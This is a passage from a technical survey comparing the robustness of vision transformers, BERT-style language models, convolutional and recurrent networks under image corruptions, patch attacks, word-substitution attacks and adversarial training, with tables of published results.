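The gap narrows when the convolutional network is better trained or better designed. Paul and Chen matched the pretraining data, but ViT used dropout and a different optimiser. Bai and colleagues closed a little over half of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S by trying various combinations of learning-rate schedule, optimiser and augmentation on ResNet-50. In the fourth row, the two models have almost the same clean accuracy, about 80%, and the transformer leads by three points with half as many parameters.

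Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's architecture accounts for most of the remaining advantage. They supported this by training each model to imitate the other. The transformer was still more robust, with a corruption error of 49.3 for a DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 and 54.2 for a ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) also supports this conclusion. Its best ResNet-50, which used the DeiT recipe and two design improvements, classified 52.1% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 57.1% for a small vision transformer with the same recipe.

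In the last row of the table, a redesigned ResNet without attention matched or slightly beat DeiT-S on ImageNet-C at a similar clean accuracy (79.3% against 79.8%). The architecture may well matter, but self-attention is not the only design that gives good corruption robustness.

Robustness also depends on the amount of training data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that, when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, ViT-L/16 had an accuracy of 49.3% on corrupted images, compared with 53.4% for ResNet-101x3. ViT-L/16 did better after pretraining on ImageNet-21k (70.0% against 63.1%) and on JFT-300M (76.1% against 69.2%). They concluded that transformers need a large pretraining set to outperform ResNets. However, DeiT-S did so without a large pretraining set in tests by Bai and colleagues, possibly because its strong augmentation made up for the smaller dataset.

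Paul and Chen found that ViT consistently outperformed BiT on individual corruptions except changes of contrast, and they left the reason open. ViT-L/16 scored 20.0% on a test of whether a change of background can mislead the model, below an ordinary ResNet-50 (22.3%) but far above BiT (3.8%).

ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult but unaltered photographs, may be harder for ResNets by design, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out, because its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Results on it also vary between studies. Paul and Chen report 28.1% for ViT-L/16, 4.3 times the accuracy of BiT-M R101x3, which implies about 6.5% for the ResNet. For models of the same types and with the same pretraining data, Bhojanapalli and colleagues report the same score for the transformer but 25.0% for the ResNet, almost four times as high. A difference in image preparation could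 be responsible. Resolution, for example, has a large effect on this test. The redesigned ResNets scored 12 to 14% at 224 pixels and 19 to 22% at 320, while DeiT-S rose only from 19.9% to 23.6%.

None of these results supports the claim that self-attention makes trained models fragile under ordinary noise and damage. At worst, transformers trained on little data with weak augmentation are less robust than ResNets of similar size.

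### How one changed patch can affect every token

An attacker allowed to alter one patch completely can exploit attention more directly than one who makes small pixel changes. If the altered patch's key scores highly with the queries of many tokens, all of those tokens shift their attention weights towards it.

In an example with three tokens, the queries are (2, 1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 1), and the keys are (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). Dividing the dot products by √4 gives each token a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the other two. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.58 for the token itself and 0.21 for each of the others. With values of 10, 20 and 30, the first two outputs are 16.4 and 20.0.

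Now suppose an attacker alters the third patch so that its key becomes (4, 0, 0, 0). All three queries have a 2 in the first position, so the altered key scores 8/2 = 4 with each. For the first token, the scores are now 1, 0 and 4, their exponentials are 2.7, 1 and 54.6, and the third token receives 94% of the weight. The same happens for the second token. The outputs of the first two tokens become 28.9 and 29.2, close to the third token's value of 30.

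If the attacker also raises the third value to 100, the two outputs rise to about 94 and 95. With the original weights, the same change in value would have raised each by only 15. The altered key therefore lets the attacker control most of what the other tokens receive.

The attack works in this example because the queries share a component. A key's average score over all queries equals its score with the average query. If the queries averaged to zero, a key that scored high with some would have to score low with others, and no single patch could draw attention from every token.

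The score an altered token needs to dominate a query's attention also depends on the number of tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and ViT adds one classification token. If the other 196 scores are equal, the altered token's score must exceed them by 5.3 to receive half of a query's attention weight and by 7.5 to receive 90%. Layer normalisation limits the size of the vectors, so whether an attacker can reach such scores depends on the learned weight matrices.

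A 3 by 3 convolutional filter passes a change only to adjacent positions, and its weights do not depend on the image. The effect can still spread across the image over many layers, so convolutional networks are not immune to patches, but an attacker can't redirect a filter the way a key redirects attention. But attention can give a damaged patch almost no weight if its key scores low, so an accidental blemish may do little harm even though a patch of the same size optimised by an attacker does a great deal.

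Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested how much trained vision transformers depend on attention between distant patches. When they allowed attention only between nearby patches, accuracy declined gradually, even though the models had trained without this restriction. Blocking attention between patches reduced accuracy markedly in the first layers but had relatively little effect in the last ones. Long-range attention may therefore contribute less to clean accuracy than expected from the design, but an attacker can still use it unless the model restricts it.

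### Experiments with patches

Bai and colleagues used the Texture Patch Attack, which adds patches to an image, using textures from a predefined dictionary. With four patches covering at most 10% of the image, accuracy was 47.7% for DeiT-S and 19.7% for ResNet-50. The transformer appeared far more robust, even though its attention could spread the effect of a patch.

Differences in augmentation explained the gap. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, but ResNet-50 had not. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, which resembles a patch attack. The table shows how ResNet-50 performed when Bai and colleagues trained it with the same kinds of augmentation. RandAugment applies random image adjustments, and Mixup blends two whole images.

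| Model and augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under texture patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

With ten patches, the best ResNet-50 scored 34.5% and DeiT-S about 29%. Neither family had a large advantage in this experiment once both had trained on images with pasted rectangles. But because the textures come from a fixed dictionary, the experiment does not test patches designed to attract attention.

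In contrast to the earlier results, *Patch-Fool* (2022) found vision transformers consistently more vulnerable than convolutional networks to an attack that concentrates its changes in individual patches. The paper argues against a common explanation of those earlier results, that transformers resist local perturbations because they combine information from the whole image. Tests with two variants, Sparse and Mild Patch-Fool, suggested that which architecture is more robust depends on how densely and how strongly the attack alters each patch.

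This is the clearest evidence that transformers are more brittle, and it fits the calculation above. A large change to one token can shift the weights of all the others, whereas a limit of a fraction of a brightness step per pixel restricts how much any one key can change. The result doesn't establish that transformers are weaker against every kind of patch, and the texture experiment is a counterexample. Because the results depend on density and strength, a different limit on the attacker can also change which architecture is more robust.

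Cutting an image into patches could also make a model sensitive to small shifts, which move content from one patch to another. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried 2,511 combinations of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees, and counted an image as an error if any combination made the model misclassify it. Transformers with 16-pixel-wide patches did about as well as comparable ResNets. Transformers with 32-pixel-wide patches did considerably worse, so part of the sensitivity depends on patch size rather than on attention itself.

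### The claim in later papers

Some later papers nevertheless cite this literature as if it had shown a general weakness in transformers. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, write that transformers are "more vulnerable to adversarial inputs than CNNs". One of the three papers they cite for this claim is by Bai and colleagues, who denied that transformers are more robust to attacks but did not find them less robust. Their transformer matched or slightly outperformed the ResNet under small pixel changes.

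Another of the three, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), is about adversarial training, and results from adversarially trained models cannot show that self-attention makes conventionally trained models more vulnerable.

Takahashi and colleagues have better support when they call vision transformers especially susceptible to patch attacks and cite *Patch-Fool*, although that paper's ranking of the architectures depends on how the attack distributes its changes. Their own experiments do not rely on the general claim, because they compare standard attention with differential attention, a variant that subtracts one attention map from another, and include no convolutional network.

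## How robust are attention-based language models to altered text?

Changing a few words can mislead an attention-based language model, although such models withstand single-word changes better than earlier recurrent networks. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced words in film reviews with near-synonyms to attack BERT, a transformer widely used for classifying text. Its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 10.3%. Regularisers that encourage a model to give the same answer to similar inputs recover part of this loss, mostly without lowering accuracy on unaltered text. But similar texts can have opposite meanings, so a model can also make mistakes by reacting too little to a change.

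### Small edits and changes of meaning

Every edit to a text replaces, adds or removes whole tokens, and the size of an edit does not reliably show how much it changes the meaning. Changing "safe" to "harmless" in "This toy is safe" should not change a model's answer, but inserting "not" should reverse it. In the earlier beagle example, language models' output often did not change when "not" was inserted.

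A model should ignore harmless edits but respond to edits that change the meaning, and these two requirements can conflict. Suppose a sentence and its negation have vectors a distance of 1 apart, and the model's class scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The gap between two class scores can then change by at most √2 from one sentence to the other. To classify both correctly, the model needs a positive gap for one and a negative gap for the other, so it can give both a margin of at most about 0.7. A margin of 2 for both would require a constant of at least 2.8. If a harmless synonym also moves the vector by 1, a low constant limits the unwanted response to the synonym and the necessary response to the negation equally.

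A definition of adversarial text therefore has to refer to meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, count an altered sentence as adversarial only if a human would give it the same label as the original and the model gives it a different one. People can't judge every candidate that an attack program generates, so these programs use automatic checks instead. Li and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.84 from a separate sentence-encoding model. They also allowed at most 50 possible replacements per word and limited the share of changed words to 30% in news items and 10% in the longer film reviews.

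Even these limits leave too many altered versions to check. In a news item of 44 words, the average length, an attacker can choose 13 words and replace each in 50 ways. That gives about 6 × 10³² versions before the similarity rule removes any, but Li and colleagues allowed only 2,200 queries to the model for a text of that length. The attacks therefore search greedily. They find the words that most affect the model's output and try substitutes for them one at a time, so they can miss versions that the model would get wrong.

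### Self-attention and recurrent networks

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, compared BERT with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The LSTM also had an attention layer, so the comparison is between self-attention and recurrence, not between models with and without attention. They also tested a three-layer BERT without pretraining, which helped separate the effect of the architecture from that of pretraining.

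The main experiment used 100 Yelp reviews that all three models had correctly classified as positive or negative. Each attack replaced a single word. The table shows how often this changed the model's answer, in per cent.

| Replacement | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word in a random place | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Synonym from a list | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Any word, in place of the one with the most attention | 62 | 17 | 35 |
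| Any word, in place of the one with the least attention | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Any word, in the place that most affects the output | 79 | 52 | 53 |
| The same, with a limit on the change in the sentence's vector | 78 | 50 | 53 |

Random replacements had almost no effect, while the strongest search succeeded on at least half of the reviews. Pretraining made no real difference to BERT under that search, so the architecture probably accounts for much of BERT's advantage over the LSTM. Pretraining did appear to help against synonyms. The clearest exception to BERT's advantage was the attack on the word that received the least attention, which misled the BERT without pretraining twice as often as the LSTM.

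BERT also did better than the LSTM on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The strongest attack succeeded on 75% of examples for BERT and 95% for the LSTM. For English-to-German translation, Hsieh and colleagues put one common typing error into each sentence. The LSTM's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 25.1 to 13.4, and a transformer's fell from 34.9 to 26.0. The two translation systems were trained differently, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

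Some of the successful attacks on reviews changed the review's meaning, so the model was right to change its answer. One put "never" in front of "a nice treat", and BERT switched from positive to negative. Hsieh and colleagues showed people examples from the attack with the limit on the sentence's vector. The raters kept the original label for 68.8% of the texts aimed at BERT and 52.1% of those aimed at the LSTM, which is close to guessing between two labels. If we count only the texts whose label people kept, the success rates fall from 50% to about 34% for BERT and from 78% to about 41% for the LSTM. This correction is rough, because raters also misjudge some unaltered reviews, but it removes most of the gap between the models.

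Hsieh and colleagues explain the remaining advantage by how a changed word affects the attention scores. When one word's vector changes, every other token's score with that word changes, but its scores with the remaining words in that layer do not. If the token vectors point in random directions on a sphere of radius 1, the expected change in each affected score is at most

‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ δ/√d

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, δ is the length of the change and d is the number of entries in a token vector. With 1,024 entries, as in the large version of BERT, √d is 32, so most tokens barely react. In a simple recurrent network, the changed word alters the running summary and with it every later state.

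The assumption of random directions is strong. If many queries share a component, as in the earlier example of an altered patch, a single new key can score highly with all of them, and an attacker can search for a word that has such a key. The measured difference between BERT and the LSTM was smaller than the theory suggests. When an attacker changed one word, BERT's internal vectors changed by 56% of their length on average and the LSTM's by 83%.

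### Asking for the same answer nearby

SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT are methods for fine-tuning, when a pretrained model learns a particular task from labelled examples. All three work with embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. They can use gradients to shift an embedding by any amount, so they don't have to search through replacement words.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add a penalty for disagreement between a model's answers on an input and on its neighbours. For n training examples with embeddings xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the model f minimises

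(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓₛ(f(zᵢ), f(xᵢ))

where the maximum is over all zᵢ within a distance ε of xᵢ. The first part is the ordinary prediction error ℓ. For classification, the model's outputs are probabilities, and the disagreement between two sets of them, P and Q, is

ℓₛ(P, Q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) + Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ)

Each of these two sums is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the probabilities shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.85 and 0.15, the disagreement is 0.02. If they shift to 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.54, although the model still prefers the same class. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it discourages changes to the model's prediction whether or not that prediction is correct. Adversarial training penalises the error on the altered input, measured against the label.

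To find a suitable zᵢ, SMART adds a little random noise to the embedding and takes one gradient step towards greater disagreement. The noise is necessary because the disagreement at xᵢ is zero, its lowest value, so the gradient there gives no direction. Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001 per entry, far less than the distance between the embeddings of two different words. SMART therefore penalises how steeply the output changes around each training text, but does not train the model on anything resembling a word substitution.

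SMART also limits how much the model's outputs can change from one update to the next. Jiang and colleagues designed this limit and the smoothness penalty mainly to reduce overfitting, the tendency to fit a small training set too closely. On MNLI (MultiNLI), clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% with both parts but only to 84.8% without the smoothness penalty. On the much smaller RTE dataset, it rose from 63.5% to 71.2% with both and to 70.8% without the penalty, so the penalty contributed little there.

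Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) present a form of adversarial training called FreeLB. It runs several steps of PGD on the embeddings, collects the gradient of the model's parameters at each step and then updates the model once with the average. The model learns from every point along the attack's path, not just the last one, and collecting the gradients takes almost no extra computation because the attack already does most of the work needed. Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on clean text rather than security, and BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. They note that adversarial training can instead lower the clean accuracy of image classifiers by as much as 10 to 15%.

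Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can shift embeddings is strictly stronger than one who must choose real words. This is true only if the permitted region includes the embeddings of the words the second attacker would choose. Li and colleagues found evidence that FreeLB's usual region is too small. When they raised the limit on the perturbation from 0.01 to 1, accuracy on news items under TextFooler, an attack that uses near-synonyms, rose from 30.5% to 45.8%. At the larger limit, only the number and size of the attack steps restrict the perturbation. They call the version with no limit and more steps FreeLB++.

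InfoBERT regulates what the model's internal vectors retain about the words. Its measure is mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reveals about B. For a text of n words, training maximises

I(Y; T) − nβ Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) + α Σⱼ I(Tⱼ; Z)

where Y is the label, Xᵢ a word, Tᵢ its embedding, T all the embeddings together and Z the vector for the whole sentence. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second discourages embeddings from retaining more detail about each word than the task needs. The third ties the sentence vector to a selected group of words, over which j runs.

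Wang and colleagues select the group by computing how sensitive the prediction error is to each word's embedding. They leave out the words with the highest sensitivity, which an attacker could exploit, and those with the lowest, which are often punctuation or other uninformative tokens. This rule may work poorly for negation. The error may be highly sensitive to a word such as "not" because that word decides the answer, and the method would then discourage the sentence vector from relying on it.

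Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between performance on clean and adversarial text. The bound falls as the embeddings retain less information about the words, which supports the second term, but it contains a constant that training doesn't reduce. An embedding that held no information about its word would minimise the information terms but be useless for any task.

### Attacks aimed at the defended model

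In their own tests, Wang and colleagues used TextFooler to create texts that fooled ordinary models, then gave those texts to the defended models. On SNLI, a task like MultiNLI, ordinary BERT scored 0% on the texts made against it. InfoBERT raised this to 36.7%, FreeLB to 46.6% and the two together to 50.8%.

This test greatly favours any model that differs from the one the texts were made against. Undefended RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pretraining, scored 56.6% on the same texts. The reverse comparison shows the same advantage. On texts made against RoBERTa, undefended BERT scored 44.9% and the best defended RoBERTa scored 43.4%. The gains therefore show that the old adversarial texts no longer work, but an attacker could make new ones.

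Li and colleagues avoided this problem by running a new attack on each defended model, using 1,000 texts per dataset. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on news items (AG News) and film reviews (IMDB). BERT-Attack uses a second copy of BERT to propose substitutes that fit the context.

| Training | News, clean | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Reviews, clean | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-Attack |
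|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary, plus attacked texts as extra data | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

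InfoBERT matched FreeLB on news but was clearly worse on reviews. FreeLB++ was the best of these methods in three of the four attack tests, but on news it was slightly worse than FreeLB under BERT-Attack. Adding attacked texts to the training data worked well on news, but it requires knowing the attack in advance. The comparison did not include SMART, and Jiang and colleagues did not test it on word substitutions either, so its gains elsewhere don't show that it is robust to them.

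The ranking also changes with the task. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) gives results for QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Under TextFooler, InfoBERT scored 18.0%, FreeLB++ 16.4% and FreeLB 12.8%. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB was highest of the three at 21.4% and InfoBERT lowest at 13.1%. For film reviews under TextFooler, *ART* lists 29.2% for InfoBERT, ten points above the figure from Li and colleagues, although the two papers give the same figure for ordinary BERT and nearly the same one for FreeLB. With the higher figure, InfoBERT and FreeLB are about equal on that test.

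Even a freshly generated attack can fail against a model that isn't robust. Li and colleagues tested SAFER, a method that classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. On news text attacked with TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. Voting hides the small changes in score that guide the attack's search, a problem similar to gradient masking in image models. Li and colleagues recommend averaging when researchers want to demonstrate robustness.

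### Distracting text and larger models

An irrelevant sentence can mislead a model even when the original words remain unchanged. Adversarial SQuAD tests this by adding a distracting sentence to a passage that the model must answer a question about. On the harder of its two versions, RoBERTa's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell from 93.5 to 72.9. Wang and colleagues raised this to 76.3 with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, and to 78.5 with InfoBERT, while scores on ordinary passages hardly changed. This comparison again used a fixed set of texts.

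Adding relevant training data can help much more than adding a regulariser. Adversarial NLI consists of examples that people wrote to mislead BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa trained on ordinary data scored 33.2% on it, about what guessing among three labels would give, and the InfoBERT regulariser raised this to 36.2%. Adding training examples from Adversarial NLI and one other dataset raised the score of RoBERTa without a regulariser to 53.7%. With the same extra data, RoBERTa scored 56.2% with FreeLB, 57.1% with SMART and 58.3% with InfoBERT and FreeLB combined.

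The models in these experiments are small by current standards. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters and RoBERTa's large version has 356 million. Bouri and colleagues used BERT's base version and left larger models to future work. The results also do not isolate the effect of scale. In the experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, for example, the smaller BERT had fewer layers and no pretraining.

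Research on current language models often concerns deliberate manipulation rather than accidental changes. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that crafted prompts succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a model that graded other models' answers. The "input sequence variations" in the thesis are all attacks of this general kind, so its success rates don't show how often a typing error or a paraphrase changes a model's answer.

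The thesis also proposes a robustness measure for models that generate text, which have no single label to preserve. It compares the model's probabilities for each next token before and after a small change to the input, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded and related to the disagreement measure in SMART. As with SMART, a small divergence is desirable only if the change preserves the meaning. Adding "not", for example, should often change the probabilities a great deal.

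## How much robustness does adversarial training give attention models?

Adversarial training makes vision transformers much more robust, but they still misclassify many attacked images. Without it, they score close to 0% on ImageNet when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 4/255. Good adversarial training recipes raise this to about 44 to 48% for small transformers and almost 60% for the best large ones. They also lower accuracy on clean images by roughly eight percentage points and at least double the computation needed for training. Modern convolutional networks gain about as much robustness, so the benefit does not depend on self-attention.

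### The objective and one training step

For N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, ℓ is its prediction error, and the inner maximum is over all perturbations δᵢ that change no pixel value by more than ε. FreeLB, described earlier for text, applies the same idea to word embeddings.

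Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack, usually PGD. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and give each a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run PGD from there for the chosen number of attack steps, each of which shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the error. Leave the model's parameters alone.
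3. Compute the error on the attacked images, and change the parameters to reduce it.

Suppose the budget is 8/255, α is 2/255, and one pixel value starts with a random shift of +3/255. If the gradient is positive three times in a row, the shift grows to 5/255, then 7/255, then stops at 8/255 because 9/255 would exceed the budget.

### The cost in computation and clean accuracy

An ordinary training step runs the network forwards and backwards once. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with a K-step attack takes about K + 1 times as much compute. Ten steps are practical on small images, but researchers mostly use one to three on ImageNet.

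Adversarial training can leave errors uncorrected if the attack it uses is too weak. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained several sizes of XCiT, a transformer whose attention weights link feature channels rather than image patches. When trained with one attack step, their largest model, XCiT-L12, scored 43.8% under AutoAttack, below the 45.2% of the medium-sized XCiT-M12, although it had scored higher than XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD. When trained with two attack steps, XCiT-L12 reached 47.6% under AutoAttack.

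Further attack steps may add little robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tested this on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design ideas taken from transformers. A second attack step raised the robust accuracy of a small ConvNeXt from 46.4% to 47.5%, and a third step added 0.7 points in a longer training run.

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of all three XCiT models on unaltered images. They scored 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% after ordinary training, but 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8% after adversarial training.

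Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can conflict. Suppose every image has a strong feature, worth +1 or −1, that matches the class 90% of the time, and a faint one, worth +0.01 or −0.01, that always matches. A classifier that uses only the faint feature has a clean accuracy of 100%, but an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.02 can reverse the faint feature's sign every time, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 90% with or without the attack. Adversarial training favours the second classifier, whose clean accuracy is ten percentage points lower.

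### What transformers need from the training recipe

Transformers can fail completely under adversarial training without gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues trained several types on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Without clipping, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10%, the score for guessing among ten classes. With clipping, they reached 48.3% and 47.3% under AutoAttack. Clipping made almost no difference to convolutional networks.

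Ordinary pretraining on ImageNet also raised the robustness of a ViT-B by about 20 points. A ViT-B that started from random parameters could not fit even its attacked training images well. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k was no better than pretraining on ImageNet-1k.

Mo and colleagues then added two methods that weaken the attack early in training. Attention random dropping uses the fact that a gradient flows back through each block by two routes, the attention layer and the residual connection around it. In simplified notation, the backward pass multiplies the gradient by

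u · ∂A/∂z + 1

where ∂A/∂z is the derivative of the attention layer's output with respect to its input, and the 1 comes from the residual connection. The method sets u to 0 with probability p, which closes the attention route, and to 1 otherwise. The model's forward calculation stays the same. Perturbation random masking removes the perturbation from a random share of the patches before each attack step. Both p and the masked share fall steadily from 1 to 0 during a warm-up of 5 to 20 epochs, after which training continues with the full attack.

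The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack. ConViT is a transformer with a built-in preference for nearby patches.

| Model | Data and budget | Adversarial training | With both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Swin-B | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| ConViT-B | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 4/255 | 28.8 | 34.6 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.9 | 38.6 |

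The methods helped most where adversarial training alone had worked poorly. Elsewhere the gains were under one percentage point, and some of that may be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues chose the best of four warm-up lengths for each model and method, and they did not report how much results varied between repeated runs. On Swin-B, attention dropping without masking lowered robust accuracy from 46.9% to 44.4%. The results therefore support a gentle start to training more clearly than any special treatment of attention.

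Debenedetti and colleagues used a simpler warm-up, in which the perturbation budget grows from zero to 4/255 over ten epochs. They also used lighter data augmentation than is customary for transformers and raised weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, from 0.05 to 0.5. On ImageNet, the small XCiT-S12 scored 28.7% with the customary recipe and 29.4% with the warm-up. Lighter augmentation then raised the score to 38.8%, and stronger weight decay raised it to 41.8%. The researchers suggest that attacked images are already so hard to learn that heavy augmentation wastes the network's capacity.

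The recipe also helps models without attention. It raised DeiT-S from 32.7% to 37.9%, but a small ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that had failed to train with the usual recipe, reached 44.4%. That was higher than XCiT-S12, a transformer of similar size.

Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation and long training help if adversarial training starts from a model that has already learned to classify ordinary ImageNet images. Debenedetti and colleagues had instead recommended light augmentation, and Mo and colleagues had seen no benefit from longer training, although they tested this only on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

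Singh and colleagues also replaced the layer that cuts an image into separate patches with a convolutional stem, which uses a few convolutional layers to produce the tokens gradually. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above and gives robust accuracy in per cent at 4/255.

| Training | ViT-S | ViT-S with convolutional stem | ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 epochs | 31.8 | 34.4 | 37.6 |
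| Start from an ordinary trained model | 39.1 | 44.3 | 42.2 |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2 | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 49.5 |

Heavy augmentation did not improve the transformers' robust accuracy after 50 epochs of training, which partly agrees with Debenedetti and colleagues. It helped only when training ran longer. Together, the training recipe and the stem raised ViT-S's robust accuracy by 16 points without changing the attention formula.

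### Attacks that training did not include

A model can be robust to the attack it trained on and still be weak against others. Singh and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. They then tested against ℓ2 attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 2 and ℓ1 attacks whose absolute changes to all pixel values total at most 75, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can change a 224 by 224 image by about 2,360 in total. The ℓ1 limit is only 3% of that, but an ℓ1 attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels.

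The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. Isotropic ConvNeXt has the same overall layout as a vision transformer but uses convolutions in place of attention. The first two models are the similarly sized pair from Bai and colleagues, and their figures come from Singh and colleagues' re-evaluation.

| Model | ℓ∞ (used in training) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.5 | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| DeiT-S | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
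| ViT-S | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.8 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 were almost equally robust to the attack used in training, but DeiT-S was far more robust to the other two attacks. Among the largest models, the transformer was also more robust to attacks not used in training.

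However, attention is probably not the main reason. ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S differ mainly in their attention layers, and they scored within about one point of each other on all three attacks. Adding a convolutional stem raised the ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores of both models by about 12 points. Singh and colleagues could not explain why the stem helps so much.

Robustness to small pixel changes does not guarantee robustness to natural corruption either. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in *RobustBench* with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In heavy fog, a conventionally trained network classified 74.4% of images correctly, while three adversarially trained ones got 22 to 39% right. Averaged over all types of corruption, though, adversarial training did help on this dataset.

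### The scores that other remedies have to match

The best attention-based and convolutional models perform similarly on ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 4/255, taken from the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues maintain.

| Model | Main operation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Attention | 78.6 | 59.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolution | 78.0 | 58.5 |
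| Swin-B | Attention | 76.2 | 56.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | Convolution | 75.9 | 56.1 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | Attention | 76.3 | 54.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | Convolution | 72.7 | 49.5 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | Attention | 72.6 | 48.1 |
| ResNet-50, no defence | Convolution | 76.5 | 0.0 |

The score of 59.7% is the highest in this list but may not be the current record, because the newest models listed date from 2024 and the full leaderboard includes others that can't be downloaded. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L from the leaderboard, together with an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101. According to the paper, the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three, so differences in robust accuracy between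 such models can't be attributed to architecture alone.

On the small images of CIFAR-10, convolutional networks are well ahead of transformers. At a budget of 8/255, the best convolutional network in the list scores 73.7% and the best transformer, XCiT-L12, scores 57.6%. Mo and colleagues suggest that transformers need a better way to adapt to low resolution.

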